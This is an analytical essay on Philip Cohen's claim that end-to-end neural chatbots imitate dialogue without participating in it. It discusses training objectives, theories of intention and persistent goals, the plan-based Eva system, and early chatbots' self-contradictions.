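# Whether neural chatbots take part in dialogue or only imitate it

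## What is an end-to-end neural chatbot, and what goes into a dialogue?

In *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research*, Philip Cohen (2018) argued that neural chatbots imitate dialogue without participating in it. He held that a participant intends to achieve something by speaking and tries another way if the first attempt fails, and that the chatbots of the time did neither.

His argument was aimed at the end-to-end neural chatbot, a single neural network that learns directly from recorded conversations to produce the next reply, with no separate parts for understanding, planning and wording. How far his argument applies today depends partly on how engineers now build and train chatbots, and partly on what one thinks a dialogue consists of.

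### Modules, or one network

The older way to build a dialogue system is to divide the work among separate modules. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes four in a typical system for helping people with tasks. One identifies what the user wants, another tracks the state of the conversation, a third (the "dialogue policy") selects the next action, and the last puts that action into words.

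*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the tracking with a restaurant search. The user asks for a cheaper restaurant, and the system records price=cheap. The user adds "Thai food, somewhere downtown", and the record becomes price=cheap, food=Thai, area=centre. The system suggests The House. When the user asks "Where is it?", the tracker keeps all of that and adds a request for an address. The policy in early commercial systems was little more than a rule to ask questions until the form was full, query the database and report the result. Better policies also depend on how confident the system is about what it heard. At low confidence, it rejects the utterance. At slightly higher confidence, it asks "Is that correct?", and at still higher confidence, it repeats the detail while asking the next question.

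Anyone who wants to know why such a system asked for a date can look inside and find an empty slot. (This doesn't make it a participant by Cohen's standard. He criticised form-filling systems as well, and wanted systems that plan what to say.)

An end-to-end network turns incoming words into a reply through a long list of numbers whose meaning no engineer fixed in advance, so it has no slots to inspect. The first such chatbots were sequence-to-sequence models, in which one half of the network compresses the incoming words into a list of numbers and the other half generates a reply from that list.

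The attraction of a single network was mostly practical. In his talk *The Problem(s) with Neural Chatbots*, Ryan Lowe, who built several of these systems, points out that each module in a divided system needs its own labelled examples, and that collecting them doesn't scale to conversation about any topic. A single network needs only conversations, which are plentiful on the internet. So social chatbots moved to single networks that mimic human talk, while systems for booking and ordering stayed mostly modular, as Gao and colleagues describe.

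### What next-word training rewards

The training objective fits on one line. For a reply made of the words $w_1, \dots, w_N$, training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(w_n \mid \text{earlier turns},\, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next, given the context so far. A probability of 1 contributes zero and anything lower contributes a negative number, so the sum is a running penalty for being wrong about the next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

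In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, Alice asks, "Do you want to go to the cinema?" and Bill answers, "I have to work." If a training corpus contains this exchange, the network receives Alice's question and a marker that her turn is over, then assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might give "Yes" 0.3, "Sure" 0.2 and "I" 0.1 (the figures are invented). The true next word is "I", which contributes log 0.1, or about −2.30, to the log-likelihood, and training adjusts the weights to make "I" slightly more probable in this position.

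Training then discards "Yes", the word the network rated most probable. The network next has to predict "have" from Alice's question plus the correct word "I". Continuing from the true text during training, rather than from the network's own guesses, is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin, *Large Language Models*). If "have", "to" and "work" get probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the whole reply scores about −6.73.

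Bill presumably answered as he did because he wanted to turn Alice down, perhaps gently. The sum has a term for the word "work" but none for his reason, and it would be the same if Bill were lying. The network may still learn something about such reasons, since tracking why people decline invitations would help it predict their words. But the objective doesn't require the network to have a reason of its own.

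Software generates a reply with the same kind of prediction, one word at a time. In a toy example with a four-word vocabulary, the textbook's network continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats until the network produces a stop marker. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the most likely words even more likely. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Because the draw is random, a chatbot can answer the same question in different ways.

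The builders themselves used a word close to "imitating". In *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) wrote that their approach "aims to emulate the dialogues in the training corpus", in contrast to systems that learn to maximise success at a task. The corpus was itself invented talk, made up of 196,308 three-turn exchanges from the scripts of 484 films. The builders thought a network could emulate the speakers only by carrying out understanding, reasoning and decision making somewhere inside itself. Cohen's contrast between imitating and participating assumes that a system can imitate without participating much, and this is roughly where he and the builders disagree.

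Lowe was less hopeful. He suggested that training on fixed collections of conversation mainly teaches the statistical structure of language and leaves out its function, meaning what people use it to do. One symptom he described was that networks of this kind kept producing "I don't know", because such replies are fairly probable after almost anything.

### What changed between 2015 and 2026

For some years the training method stayed much the same while the networks grew. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, describe how the training data changed. Around 2020, Google's Meena learned from social media conversations and Facebook's Blender from Reddit. LaMDA, which Google described in 2022, learned from dialogue and other public web documents. GPT-3 was a general language model that would act as a chatbot if prompted the right way.

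Today's chatbots are developed from the general models. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text over a very large corpus, which includes conversation among many other kinds of text. This stage, called pretraining, uses the same sum of logarithms as before, and a model with no further training is a poor conversational partner. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The response is useless as a reply, though it's quite reasonable as a continuation of the text, since a page with one such exercise probably has a second.

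Developers repair this in post-training, which works partly by example and partly by reward. The network first trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, again learning to predict words, but now only those of the response. Then people, or another model, compare two candidate responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable and the other less so. The preferred response only has to be the better of the two. In one of the textbook's examples, adapted from a real dataset, the preferred response falsely states that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

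Another kind of reward depends on correctness rather than taste. The network attempts a mathematics problem or another task with a checkable answer, and training reinforces the attempts that get it right. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many chatbots now do this in ordinary conversation too, but the products usually hide or summarise the steps, so the reply follows a good deal of text that the user doesn't see.

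Jurafsky and Martin insist that answering a question or following an instruction is still "all just predicting tokens". They are right about the mechanics of generation, since the network still draws one token after another. But "predicting" misleads if it suggests that the network is still estimating what some person would have said next. After training by reward, a word has a high probability because it tended to lead to a correct or well-rated response, whether or not any human ever wrote such a thing. The score depends on the whole response and how it turned out, so this objective differs from matching Bill's words one by one, and it could at least favour aiming at a result. It doesn't follow that the network has that aim, because a developer can reward helpful answers without giving the network an intention to help.

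The software around the network has also changed. Current models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, so the entire conversation is normally available at every step. The developer also adds a system prompt before the user's first message, a text that sets the chatbot's role and manner. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long and includes the statement that Claude "cares about people's well-being". Part of the chatbot's persona, the character it presents, is therefore text that the developer wrote and the network processes again each time.

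Tools let the network act. Its output can include a command such as a web search, a program carries out the command, and the result goes back into the context for the next round. In a sample run that the textbook reproduces, the network has to find out which devices can control a program called Front Row. Its search for "Front Row" fails and returns a list of similar titles, so it searches for "Front Row (software)", which succeeds. Cohen had complained that neural chatbots don't respond to failure by devising another way to reach their goal. The network does something similar here, although it is retrying a database query and has no hearer it was trying to reach.

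A conversation doesn't change the network's weights, so the network keeps nothing from it once it ends. Products that remember their users save notes outside the network and put them back into the context later.

"End to end on human-human conversation" describes the systems of about 2015 to 2020 but only partly describes today's chatbots. One network still turns the context into the reply, without a separate module that decides what to say. But most of its training data wasn't conversation, training with rewards has changed its replies, and other programs give it search results and notes. Cohen's conclusion would need revising for the chatbots of 2026 if it rested only on the training data, but his claim that a participant must have intentions doesn't depend on that data.

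### Intentions, speech acts and common ground

Three ideas from the study of human conversation recur in this dispute. They are easy to confuse because they nearly always occur together in ordinary talk between people.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of communicative intention in 1957. When Anne says "I know where the keys are", she intends her hearer to believe that she knows. She also intends the hearer to recognise this intention, and she intends that recognition to be the hearer's reason for believing her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second and third intentions with cases where one is missing. In one case, Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at a murder scene so that a detective will suspect Smith. The plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise Jones's intention, so Jones hasn't told the detective anything. In another case, Andy shows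 Bob a photograph of Bob's wife with another man. Andy's intention is open, but the photograph would convince Bob even if he didn't recognise that intention.

The arrangement lets people communicate more than they say. Bill's answer, "I have to work", doesn't mention the cinema, but Alice assumes he is trying to give a relevant answer, considers what he could mean, and concludes that he isn't coming.

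Grice's definition may be too strict, even for people. A railway employee who announces "The next London train departs at 4 pm" may not care whether any passenger believes it, but the announcement still seems to communicate the departure time. If that's right, a chatbot's lack of a full Gricean intention wouldn't by itself show that it communicates nothing.

Speech acts are things that people do by saying something. The idea goes back to Wittgenstein, and was developed by J. L. Austin and his student John Searle. Saying "I'll be there at six", for example, can also be making a promise. Jurafsky and Martin use four main classes of speech act. In the first, speakers commit themselves to something being true, as a traveller does when she says "I need to travel in May". In the second, they try to get the hearer to do something, as an agent does when he seeks an answer by asking "what day in May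 did you want to travel?" In the third, which includes promises and plans, they commit themselves to a future action. In the fourth, which includes thanks and apologies, they express an attitude towards the hearer. The form of a sentence doesn't settle which act it performs, since "Can you make train reservations?" may be a question about what a system can do or a polite way of asking for a ticket. The first and third classes involve commitment, which depends on what others may hold a speaker to and so goes beyond what is in the speaker's head.

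Common ground is what the people in a conversation assume they share and can rely on. Skantze and Doğruöz quote the psychologist Herbert Clark, who defined it as the sum of their "mutual, common or joint knowledge, beliefs and suppositions". If A says "Can you hand me the box?" and there are two boxes in the room, B might ask "Which one?" because they don't yet share an understanding of which box A means. Acknowledging what was said, checking it and repairing misunderstandings is called conversational grounding. (Researchers also use "grounding" in a different sense, for linking words to things in the world.) The travel agent does it almost unnoticeably by repeating "in May" in her question, which lets the client know she heard the month.

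A very simple device can do some of this work. Jurafsky and Martin borrow the design writer Don Norman's example of a lift button that lights up when someone presses it, acknowledging that the call has gone through. The engineer who added the light intended it to do this, but the button itself has no intentions.

Builders of end-to-end chatbots considered common ground from early on. Serban and colleagues gave their network a component that condensed all the earlier turns into one list of numbers, which they hoped would represent "a form of common ground between speakers". But the list could hold at most one party's record of the conversation. For that record to be common ground in Clark's sense, the user would have to rely on the same things, and the two sides would need a way to find out when they weren't.

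## Why did Philip Cohen say that such chatbots imitate dialogue without taking part in it?

Cohen's position paper is short and, in his own words, "unapologetically opinionated". The case against neural chatbots takes up only a few paragraphs near the start, and most of the rest describes what he would build instead. Written out as premises, the case is this:

1. To take part in a dialogue, a speaker must intend to achieve effects by communicating.
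2. An intention commits the agent who has it. It leads to action, and if the action fails the agent tries again, provided it believes that success is still possible.
3. Neural chatbots don't try to achieve anything with their utterances, and they don't look for another means when an utterance fails.
4. So neural chatbots have no intentions of this kind.
5. So they don't take part in dialogue, and what they do is imitate it.

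The steps follow from one another, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject something in the first three lines. Cohen's view of what participation requires is a conceptual one, which he introduces with the words "I claim". His account of intention comes from a philosophical theory that he had helped to formalise decades earlier. His point about what chatbots do when they fail is a fact about the systems of 2018, and a new system could change it.

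Cohen opens with two transcripts. In one, a chatbot calls itself a lawyer and then a doctor, and in the other, a chatbot responds to a remark about a burger menu by praising a clothes shop. They make his conclusion vivid, but his argument depends on the premise about intention and hardly uses them. Nobody in either transcript tries to do something and fails, so we can't tell from them whether the chatbot would have tried again. A chatbot that kept to one profession and stayed on the subject of burgers would still fall short of Cohen's standard unless it was trying to achieve something by what it said.

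Cohen states his claim about failure without giving an example of a chatbot that failed at something and gave up. The claim was reasonable for networks trained only to predict the next word of other people's conversations.

### Smart Reply

Cohen's third example, Google's Smart Reply, is closer to his point. It suggests short answers to an email, and he remarks that these may suit many contexts, but the user still has to supply the intention.

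The way the software works makes this easy to see. *Smart Reply* (2016) describes a neural network that processes the incoming message and predicts the most likely responses, choosing only from a set engineers prepared in advance. At the time, it assisted with 10% of replies sent from the mobile version of Inbox, a Google mail program. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes the steps around the network. One model estimates the probability that the user would type a short reply. If the probability is high enough, the software finds the best-scoring responses, typically about a hundred, and narrows them down to about three, leaving out near-duplicates. If two of the suggestions are affirmative, it makes sure the other is negative, and vice versa.

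Suppose a colleague proposes lunch on Thursday, and the user's phone suggests the replies "Sure!", "Sounds great" and "Sorry, I can't". All three are suitable, and including a refusal is good design because the user, not the software, decides whether to have lunch. She accepts the invitation by tapping "Sure!". If the colleague then goes to the wrong café, the user has to phone to sort it out.

Smart Reply drafts messages for somebody else, so nobody expected it to be a participant. The kind of chatbot Cohen was criticising sends a likely reply without a user choosing it. Its developer may have had a general purpose, such as keeping people entertained, but she had no intention about this reply to this person. On Cohen's view, then, the chatbot produces words without any intention behind them.

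### Bratman's planner and the persistent goal

The account of intention behind Cohen's argument goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), who treated intentions about the future as elements of partial plans. Someone can intend to visit Lisbon in May without having chosen a flight. If she merely wanted to go, she would not yet have decided whether to, and she could have other wishes that conflict with that one. Once she intends to go, the matter is settled and the intention begins to shape what she does next.

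In lecture slides on software agents, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) list three such effects. A person with an intention has to work out how to achieve it, in this case how to get to Lisbon. She doesn't adopt other intentions that conflict with it, so she turns down a wedding in Leeds that week. She also tracks her progress and is inclined to try again if an attempt fails, for instance if the airline's website rejects her card.

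Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave this idea a formal definition in 1990. Their basic notion is the persistent goal. In the version that Cohen and Galescu (2023), in *Eva*, use for a dialogue system of their own, an agent $x$ has a persistent goal that $p$ be true, relative to a reason $q$, under these conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{pgoal}(x,p,q) \;=\;& \text{goal}(x,\Diamond p)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\text{bel}(x,p)\\ &\wedge\;\text{before}\big(\text{bel}(x,p)\vee\text{bel}(x,\Box\neg p)\vee\neg\,\text{bel}(x,q),\;\; \neg\,\text{goal}(x,\Diamond p)\big)\end{aligned}$$

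The diamond means "eventually" and the box means "always", so the agent has chosen that $p$ should come true at some point and doesn't believe that it is true yet. The long last part means that the agent can't drop the goal until it comes to believe that $p$ is true, comes to believe that $p$ will never be true, or stops believing $q$. (The 1990 version required the agent to believe that $q$ was false, whereas Eva's only requires that the agent no longer believe $q$.) "Goal" is also stricter here than in everyday use, because an agent's goals must be consistent with one another and can't include anything the agent believes is impossible.

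Suppose Maria wants Tom to know that their train leaves at six. Her $p$ is "Tom knows when the train leaves", and her $q$ is "Tom is coming with me". She sends him a message and gets no reply. She doesn't yet believe that he knows, she has no reason to think he can't find out, and she still believes he is coming. None of the three conditions for dropping the goal is met, so she keeps it and phones him. If he answers "Yes, see you at six", she can stop because she now believes he knows. She can also stop if he says he has decided to drive, because she no longer believes he is coming with her.

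Maria keeps going because a failed attempt isn't one of the formula's permitted grounds for giving up, although the formula doesn't mention trying again. She could still keep her goal all afternoon and do nothing about it, so Cohen and Levesque also worked out conditions under which a persistent goal leads an agent to plan and to form intentions.

Without the reason $q$, Maria would have to keep phoning Tom even after he had decided to drive. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent "fanatically committed" if it keeps trying until it believes it has succeeded or can't succeed.

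An intention is then a persistent goal to have done something:

$$\text{intend}(x,a,q) \;=\; \text{pgoal}(x,\ \text{done}(x,a),\ q)$$

Maria intends to phone Tom because she wants him to know the time. If he texts back while she is looking for his number, her goal is met and she drops the intention to phone. Intentions and goals can depend on one another in this way through many levels, and Cohen calls such a structure a plan.

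### Utterances as planned actions

The plan-based approach to dialogue is older than the formula and dates from the second half of the 1970s. It treats an utterance as one more action for a planner to choose, alongside sending a text or booking a table. (A planner is a program that starts from a goal and searches backwards for actions that would bring it about.)

To do this, the planner needs a description of every action. In Cohen and Galescu's example, the effect of a vaccination is that the patient is vaccinated, and its preconditions are that the patient has an appointment and is at the centre at the right time. If a precondition doesn't hold yet, the planner makes it a new goal and looks for an action that would achieve it, such as making the appointment. There are other conditions the agent can't bring about, such as the centre having vaccine and the patient being eligible for it. If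 the planner finds that one of these "applicability conditions" is false, it treats the vaccination as impossible and abandons it.

Speech acts have the same kind of description, except that they change what people believe and want. The intended effect of a question is that the asker learns the answer, so there is little point in putting it to someone who doesn't know. Informing someone of a fact makes sense if they don't already know it, and requesting an action makes sense if the speaker wants it done and believes the hearer can do it. Given a goal and these descriptions, the planner can work out that it needs to ask a question and whom to ask.

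There is a small logical difficulty in this. A system that asks a user for her date of birth has to represent that she knows the date, but it can't represent which date she has in mind, or it would have no need to ask. Cohen and Galescu handle this with the order of two symbols:

$$\exists d\;\text{bel}(\text{user},\ \text{born}(\text{user},d))$$

This means that there is a particular date which the user believes is her date of birth. With the order reversed, as in $\text{bel}(\text{user}, \exists d\,\text{born}(\text{user},d))$, it would mean only that she believes she was born on some date, which is true even of people who don't know when they were born. The older modular systems could record that a slot was empty, but not who knew the value that belonged in it.

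### A sold-out film and a table for four

Cohen best illustrates what he wants from a participant with a question about the film *Dunkirk*. Someone asks where it is playing, and the literal answer is that it's on at the Roxy at 7:30. If the respondent knows the show has sold out, that answer is true but unhelpful.

A plan-based system reaches a better answer by working out why the user is asking. People often want to know where something is so that they can go there, and they go to a cinema to watch a film. The system therefore infers that the user probably plans to find the cinema, go to it and see *Dunkirk*. It then checks whether the plan would work. The user would need a ticket and none is available, so the system gives the address and the time and adds that the show has sold out.

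The user can't see the film at the Roxy tonight, and the theory permits an agent to drop an impossible goal. But the user wanted to go to the Roxy to see the film, which is still possible. So the system looks for another showing, finds one at the Forum tomorrow at 8 with tickets left, and offers to buy a ticket.

The system also has to decide how far up the user's goals to reason. In a summary published by Wright (2020) in *Great Innovative Idea*, Cohen mentions an even higher goal, which is to be entertained for the evening. A user with that goal might prefer a different film tonight, but a user who is reviewing *Dunkirk* for a newspaper wouldn't. The theory allows for both goals, but the system has to guess which one this user has.

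Commercial assistants of the period could miss obstacles that any friend would mention. When Litman (2016), who had worked on plan recognition in the 1980s, told Apple's Siri that she was hungry, it listed 15 places nearby, some of them closed. She also wrote in her slides that researchers, herself included, had "largely abandoned" cooperative dialogue for more practical approaches.

Cohen's invented restaurant dialogue is longer and shows the planner at work within the conversation. A user asks for a table for four on Monday at the closest good restaurant to the Orpheum Theater. The system asks what time. Instead of answering, the user asks for the earliest available time. That is 6 pm, which is too early, so the system suggests 7 and the user agrees.

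This is awkward for a form-filling system, because such systems rely on the user to fill the slot and this user never names a time. The plan-based reading is simpler. The system has the goal of knowing when the user wants to eat, and its opening question was one way to achieve that. The question didn't produce an answer, but the system learned the time when the user rejected one suggestion and accepted another. Cohen thinks that any exchange should be acceptable if it leaves the system knowing the time. The exchange is also a small example of his requirement that a system try again when an utterance doesn't have the desired effect.

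After the booking, the user asks, "Can you let Sharon know?" The system treats this as a request to tell Sharon about the reservation, finds that it can't text her without her number, and asks for it. It asks because it lacks information it needs for an action it now intends, so no designer had to write a rule to ask for a phone number after a remark about Sharon.

In 2020 AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, published a version of the paper in its "blue sky" track, where it was among the winners of a competition for ambitious ideas. In its abstract, Cohen puts more weight on conversations among several people. An assistant in a family's living room, for example, would have to distinguish one person's wishes from another's. The summary on Wright's page adds that existing assistants couldn't even represent that one person is trying to persuade another to come to dinner.

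### Eva

Cohen and Galescu built Eva, a system along these lines, at the company Openstream.ai. It takes spoken or written input and replies through an animated face.

In their main example, a user asks whether there are any Covid vaccination centres nearby. Eva infers that she wants to know which ones are nearby and to go there to be vaccinated, so it gives her the address of a pharmacy six miles away and the route. The inference that she wants to be vaccinated is a guess, and Eva checks such guesses when their probability is below 0.6, so it asks whether she would like a vaccination. She says yes. To find out whether the plan can work, Eva asks the pharmacy whether it has vaccine, since the pharmacy would know, and asks the user how old she is.

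When Eva asks the user her age, she replies, "Why do you ask?" Eva explains that it needs to determine whether she is eligible, apologizes for having to ask again, and repeats the question. It still has the goal of knowing her age because none of the conditions for dropping that goal has been met. She is 45, so she is eligible only if she is an essential worker. Eva asks for her occupation, and she again asks why before saying that she is a teacher. She asks for "Monday the earliest time available", which is 9 am, and Eva makes the appointment.

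Eva also allows for cases where asking again is pointless. If a credit card company reports that a card is over its limit, Eva treats charging that card as impossible and doesn't try it again. The goal of completing the payment remains, so Eva asks for a different card.

To answer "why do you ask?", Eva traces its plan upwards from the question through the goals that led to it. The first goal is to know the user's age, which would be a useless explanation because everybody knows that people ask questions to find out the answers. At the top is the user's wish to be vaccinated, which she already knows about. Eva picks the lowest goal whose content the user doesn't already believe, which in this case is to establish whether she is eligible.

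Cohen had promised this advantage in 2018, when he wrote that a system with a plan behind its utterances could explain their purpose. Eva's explanation for asking a question comes from the same structure that produced the question. A neural chatbot can also answer "why do you ask?" sensibly, but its answer is newly generated text that may or may not describe what led to the question.

Eva does contain neural networks. One, a pretrained language model further trained on pairs of sentences and logical formulas, translates what the user says into logic. Another makes the planner's clunky sentences fluent. Cohen and Galescu won't let a language model choose the content, because it isn't sensitive to what the system is trying to convey. Cohen's 2018 paper was more open to learning. It suggested that a planner could play both sides of many conversations, and that engineers could train a dialogue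 manager on the results so that it learned to "reason, plan, and converse". So he didn't think learning itself kept a system from taking part in dialogue, but he objected to learning from transcripts of human talk in which the plans don't appear.

Most of Eva's aims begin as the user's. Eva adopts the user's goal of being vaccinated on the condition that the user has that goal, so it can drop the goal if she changes her mind. Developers wrote the descriptions of the actions, including whom each action benefits. Eva adds the intermediate goals, such as knowing the user's age and whether the pharmacy has vaccine. A Smart Reply user also supplies the aim, but she has to supply it again for every message, and the software never works out what else would have to be done.

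Cohen and Galescu decline to say whether Eva has intentions. In a footnote they claim only that it behaves as though it did, and they allow that one could perhaps speak of "approximations" of intentions and beliefs. This is sensible for engineers, but it is awkward for the 2018 argument. If behaving as though one had intentions is enough for taking part in dialogue, a neural chatbot that behaved the same way could take part too, even without an explicit planner. If taking part requires real intentions, Eva may also be imitating dialogue, though by a better method. Cohen could reply that the behaviour counts only when something inside the system acts as a plan and produces it. That seems to me the most natural reading of his work as a whole, but he doesn't defend it in the position paper.

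Cohen and Galescu acknowledge several limits in Eva. Its planning only roughly approximates finding a plan that truly achieves the goal. Its reasoning is weak on negation and causality, among other things, and it needs better ways of confirming what the parties have understood. Eva also can't discuss a new subject, such as banking, until someone describes its actions and business rules, and they consider the lack of a tool for developers to do this the most important gap.

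They also offer no comparative evaluation, and call one premature. They present Eva as "a kind of existence proof" that the logic of intention, which critics had thought too complex to be useful, can run a conversation in real time. They do set it beside other systems feature by feature. Cogent, for example, a planning system from James Allen's group, couldn't answer "why do you ask?" in its current form. But they report no trial with users, so we don't know how often Eva misjudges what people want, or whether they would rather talk to it than to a neural chatbot. (An epilogue puts some questions to ChatGPT, which had appeared after they finished the paper.)

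Cohen was still developing the plan-based approach seven years after he called for a return to it. Cohen, Galescu and Shvo revised the account of Eva in *An Explainable Collaborative Dialogue System using a Theory of Mind* (2024), and they published *A framework for building explainable collaborative multimodal dialogue systems* in a journal in December 2025.

### Idle chat and ideal planners

In every example so far, a user wants to get something done and faces an obstacle. Cohen's theory developed around such conversations. In describing the background to Eva, he and Galescu cite a long-standing view of task-oriented dialogue, in which the parties work together towards the user's goals. But Cohen's 2018 claim covers dialogue of any kind, and the chatbots he criticised include some built for chit-chat.

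Two neighbours at a bus stop remark on the rain, though neither needs to be told about it. One could say that each intends to be friendly, and the theory can accommodate this, since Eva has "rapport-building" utterances, such as "that's awful" when a user reports a reaction to a vaccine. It is harder to say what it would mean for a neighbour to fail and try again. If one only grunts, the other may well leave it at that without having concluded that friendliness was impossible, and yet he was surely taking part in the conversation.

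In *Conversational Agents for Complex Collaborative Tasks*, Allen, Galescu and colleagues (2020) argue that the techniques of the time suited very simple tasks and were unlikely to extend to complex ones. Their argument is about which tasks a system can handle, so it does not support Cohen's claim that chatbots only imitate dialogue, though it may seem to. A person who is very bad at planning an evacuation can still take part in a conversation about one.

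The theory may also fit ideal planners better than it fits people. The agents in Cohen and Levesque's logic never hold inconsistent beliefs, never forget, and accept every theorem of logic. Suppose a woman asks her brother how his interview went. He starts with a story about the train, she forgets her question, and on the way home she realises that she never found out. She dropped the goal without learning the answer, deciding that she couldn't, or ceasing to care. By the formula, she therefore never had a persistent goal of finding out, so she never intended to find out in the sense that Cohen's argument needs, even though her question was sincere.

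A defender could add to the reason $q$ that the speaker wanted to know only while the subject was on her mind. But if $q$ can be that weak, the definition no longer requires much persistence, and there is little difference between a committed speaker and a chatbot that lets things drop.

Cohen and Levesque wrote that the principles of their logic provide "specifications for artificial agents" and only "approximate a theory of human action". Bratman distinguishes more sharply between designing artificial agents and explaining human action. In an article on when it is reasonable to stick to an intention, he argues for one account as a theory of reflective planning agents like us, and conjectures that a different one may be more appropriate for designing an artificial planner with limited resources. A set of rules can therefore be a very good design for Eva even if taking part in a conversation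 doesn't require following them.

Wooldridge and colleagues' slides describe agents as "inclined" to try again, whereas Cohen writes that the agent will. Their wording suggests a milder premise, that someone who takes part in a dialogue has some aims in speaking and tends to pursue them when an attempt goes wrong. The absent-minded sister meets this condition, and the neighbours at the bus stop probably do too, while a network that only predicts likely replies still seems to fail it. But the milder premise is also easier for a chatbot to meet, because it does not require anything as strict as Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal.

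## What do contradictory answers and lost topics show?

The chatbot that called itself a lawyer and then a doctor came from an early experiment at Google. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) tested how well a sequence-to-sequence network could converse with hardly any hand-written rules. They trained one network on about 30 million tokens of chat from an IT helpdesk, and a larger one on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Subtitles don't show who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated every line as a reply to the line before it, though the same character may have spoken both.

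They scored the networks by perplexity, which is the sum of logarithms from training, averaged per word and turned back into a number of options:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(w_n\mid \text{context})\Big)$$

The reply "I have to work", with the invented probabilities used earlier (0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1), has a perplexity of about 5.4. On average, predicting each word was about as uncertain as choosing among five equally likely words. On film subtitles held back from training, the network's perplexity was 17, compared with 28 for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the four before it. On the helpdesk chats, the network's perplexity was 8, compared with 18 for a similar counting model.

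Vinyals and Le also asked the subtitle network and CleverBot, a popular chatbot that they describe as rule-based, 200 questions and had four people compare the answers. At least three of the four preferred the network on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. There were 20 ties, and the judges disagreed on the other 23. They compared answers one question at a time, so a chatbot could contradict its earlier answers without losing votes.

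### Two jobs in two answers

The subtitle network answered "i 'm a lawyer ." when asked "what is your job ?" and "i 'm a doctor ." when next asked "what do you do ?" Vinyals and Le published the exchange as an example of what was wrong with their system. CleverBot also contradicted itself on the same two questions, answering "I work in mental health" and then "I have no job".

The network may have contradicted itself because it had no access to its earlier answers. Vinyals and Le trained it to predict each sentence from the single sentence before it. If they also ran it that way, its first answer was no longer in its input when the second question arrived, so it answered the two questions independently. Their general description of the method allows the input to be everything said so far, but they don't state what the network received in the sample conversations. A test with names doesn't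 settle this, because it puts the fact and the question into one message ("my name is david . what is my name ?"). Even if the network received the whole conversation, it had not been trained to use one, because its training consisted of pairs of lines.

Vinyals and Le acknowledged that their training objective "does not capture the actual objective achieved through human communication", which is usually longer term and involves exchanging information. They had conceded part of Cohen's case three years before he made it, though they didn't conclude that their network took no part in the conversation.

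Two of their other transcripts fit Cohen's complaint about failure better than the one he quoted. In the first, a person keeps asking the subtitle network, in different words, to define morality, and says they are getting upset. The replies include "i 'm not ashamed of being a philosopher !" The person behaves just as Cohen expects of a participant whose utterance has failed, but the network doesn't respond to the fact that the question is still unanswered.

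In the second, the helpdesk network asks what error the user is getting. The user answers, "i am seeing an error related to vpn", and the network asks what the message says when the user tries to connect. Helpdesk staff routinely ask such follow-up questions, so a network that predicts what staff type next will produce them too, even though this one looks like trying again after a failure.

### Many speakers averaged into one

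A network can contradict itself even if every person in its training data is consistent. Suppose that only lawyers, doctors and teachers appear in the films, that all of them answer truthfully, and that lawyers hear one wording of the question slightly more often than doctors do. The figures are invented:

| Answer in the films | After "What is your job?" | After "What do you do?" |
|---|---|---|
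| "I'm a lawyer" | 40% | 35% |
| "I'm a doctor" | 35% | 40% |
| "I'm a teacher" | 25% | 25% |

A network that has learned these figures and always gives the most likely answer will answer "lawyer" to the first wording of the question and "doctor" to the second. A shift of five percentage points is enough to change the answer. If the software instead picks each answer at random, weighted by the percentages, the two answers will differ about two times in three.

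In symbols, the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is an average over all the speakers $s$ who might be answering:

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_{s} p(s\mid q)\;p(a\mid s,q)$$

If the first question and answer are also in the input, the average changes:

$$p(a_2\mid q_1,a_1,q_2)=\sum_{s} p(s\mid q_1,a_1,q_2)\;p(a_2\mid s,q_2)$$

Only a lawyer would have first answered "I'm a lawyer", so the doctors and teachers drop out of the sum and the second answer is also "lawyer". (The network doesn't store a list of speakers, but a good predictor's output has to come close to the result of this sum.) The contradiction therefore disappears if the network receives the earlier answer and has learned to use it. The calculation doesn't require an intention to be believed or to be anyone in particular.

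Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) gave much the same diagnosis in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*. They wrote that a network picks the most likely response, which is in effect "a consensus response" of everyone in the training data. Their network, trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation, answered Los Angeles when asked where it lived, Madrid when asked which city, and England when asked which country. It answered 16 to "How old are you?" and 18 to "What's your age?", and gave both psychology and English literature as the subject it had studied.

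A consensus answer can still be a good one. Li and colleagues point out in a footnote that "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer to "Are you pregnant?" Consensus answers are a problem for facts that vary from person to person, such as where someone lives.

### The burger menu and the clothes shop

In Cohen's other transcript, someone wishes that a restaurant offered a vegetarian option besides its "shroomburger". The chatbot replies, "This is the best j.crew in the world. Try the lemonade!" (J.Crew is a clothing chain.) Cohen took the reply as a failure to track the conversation's topic.

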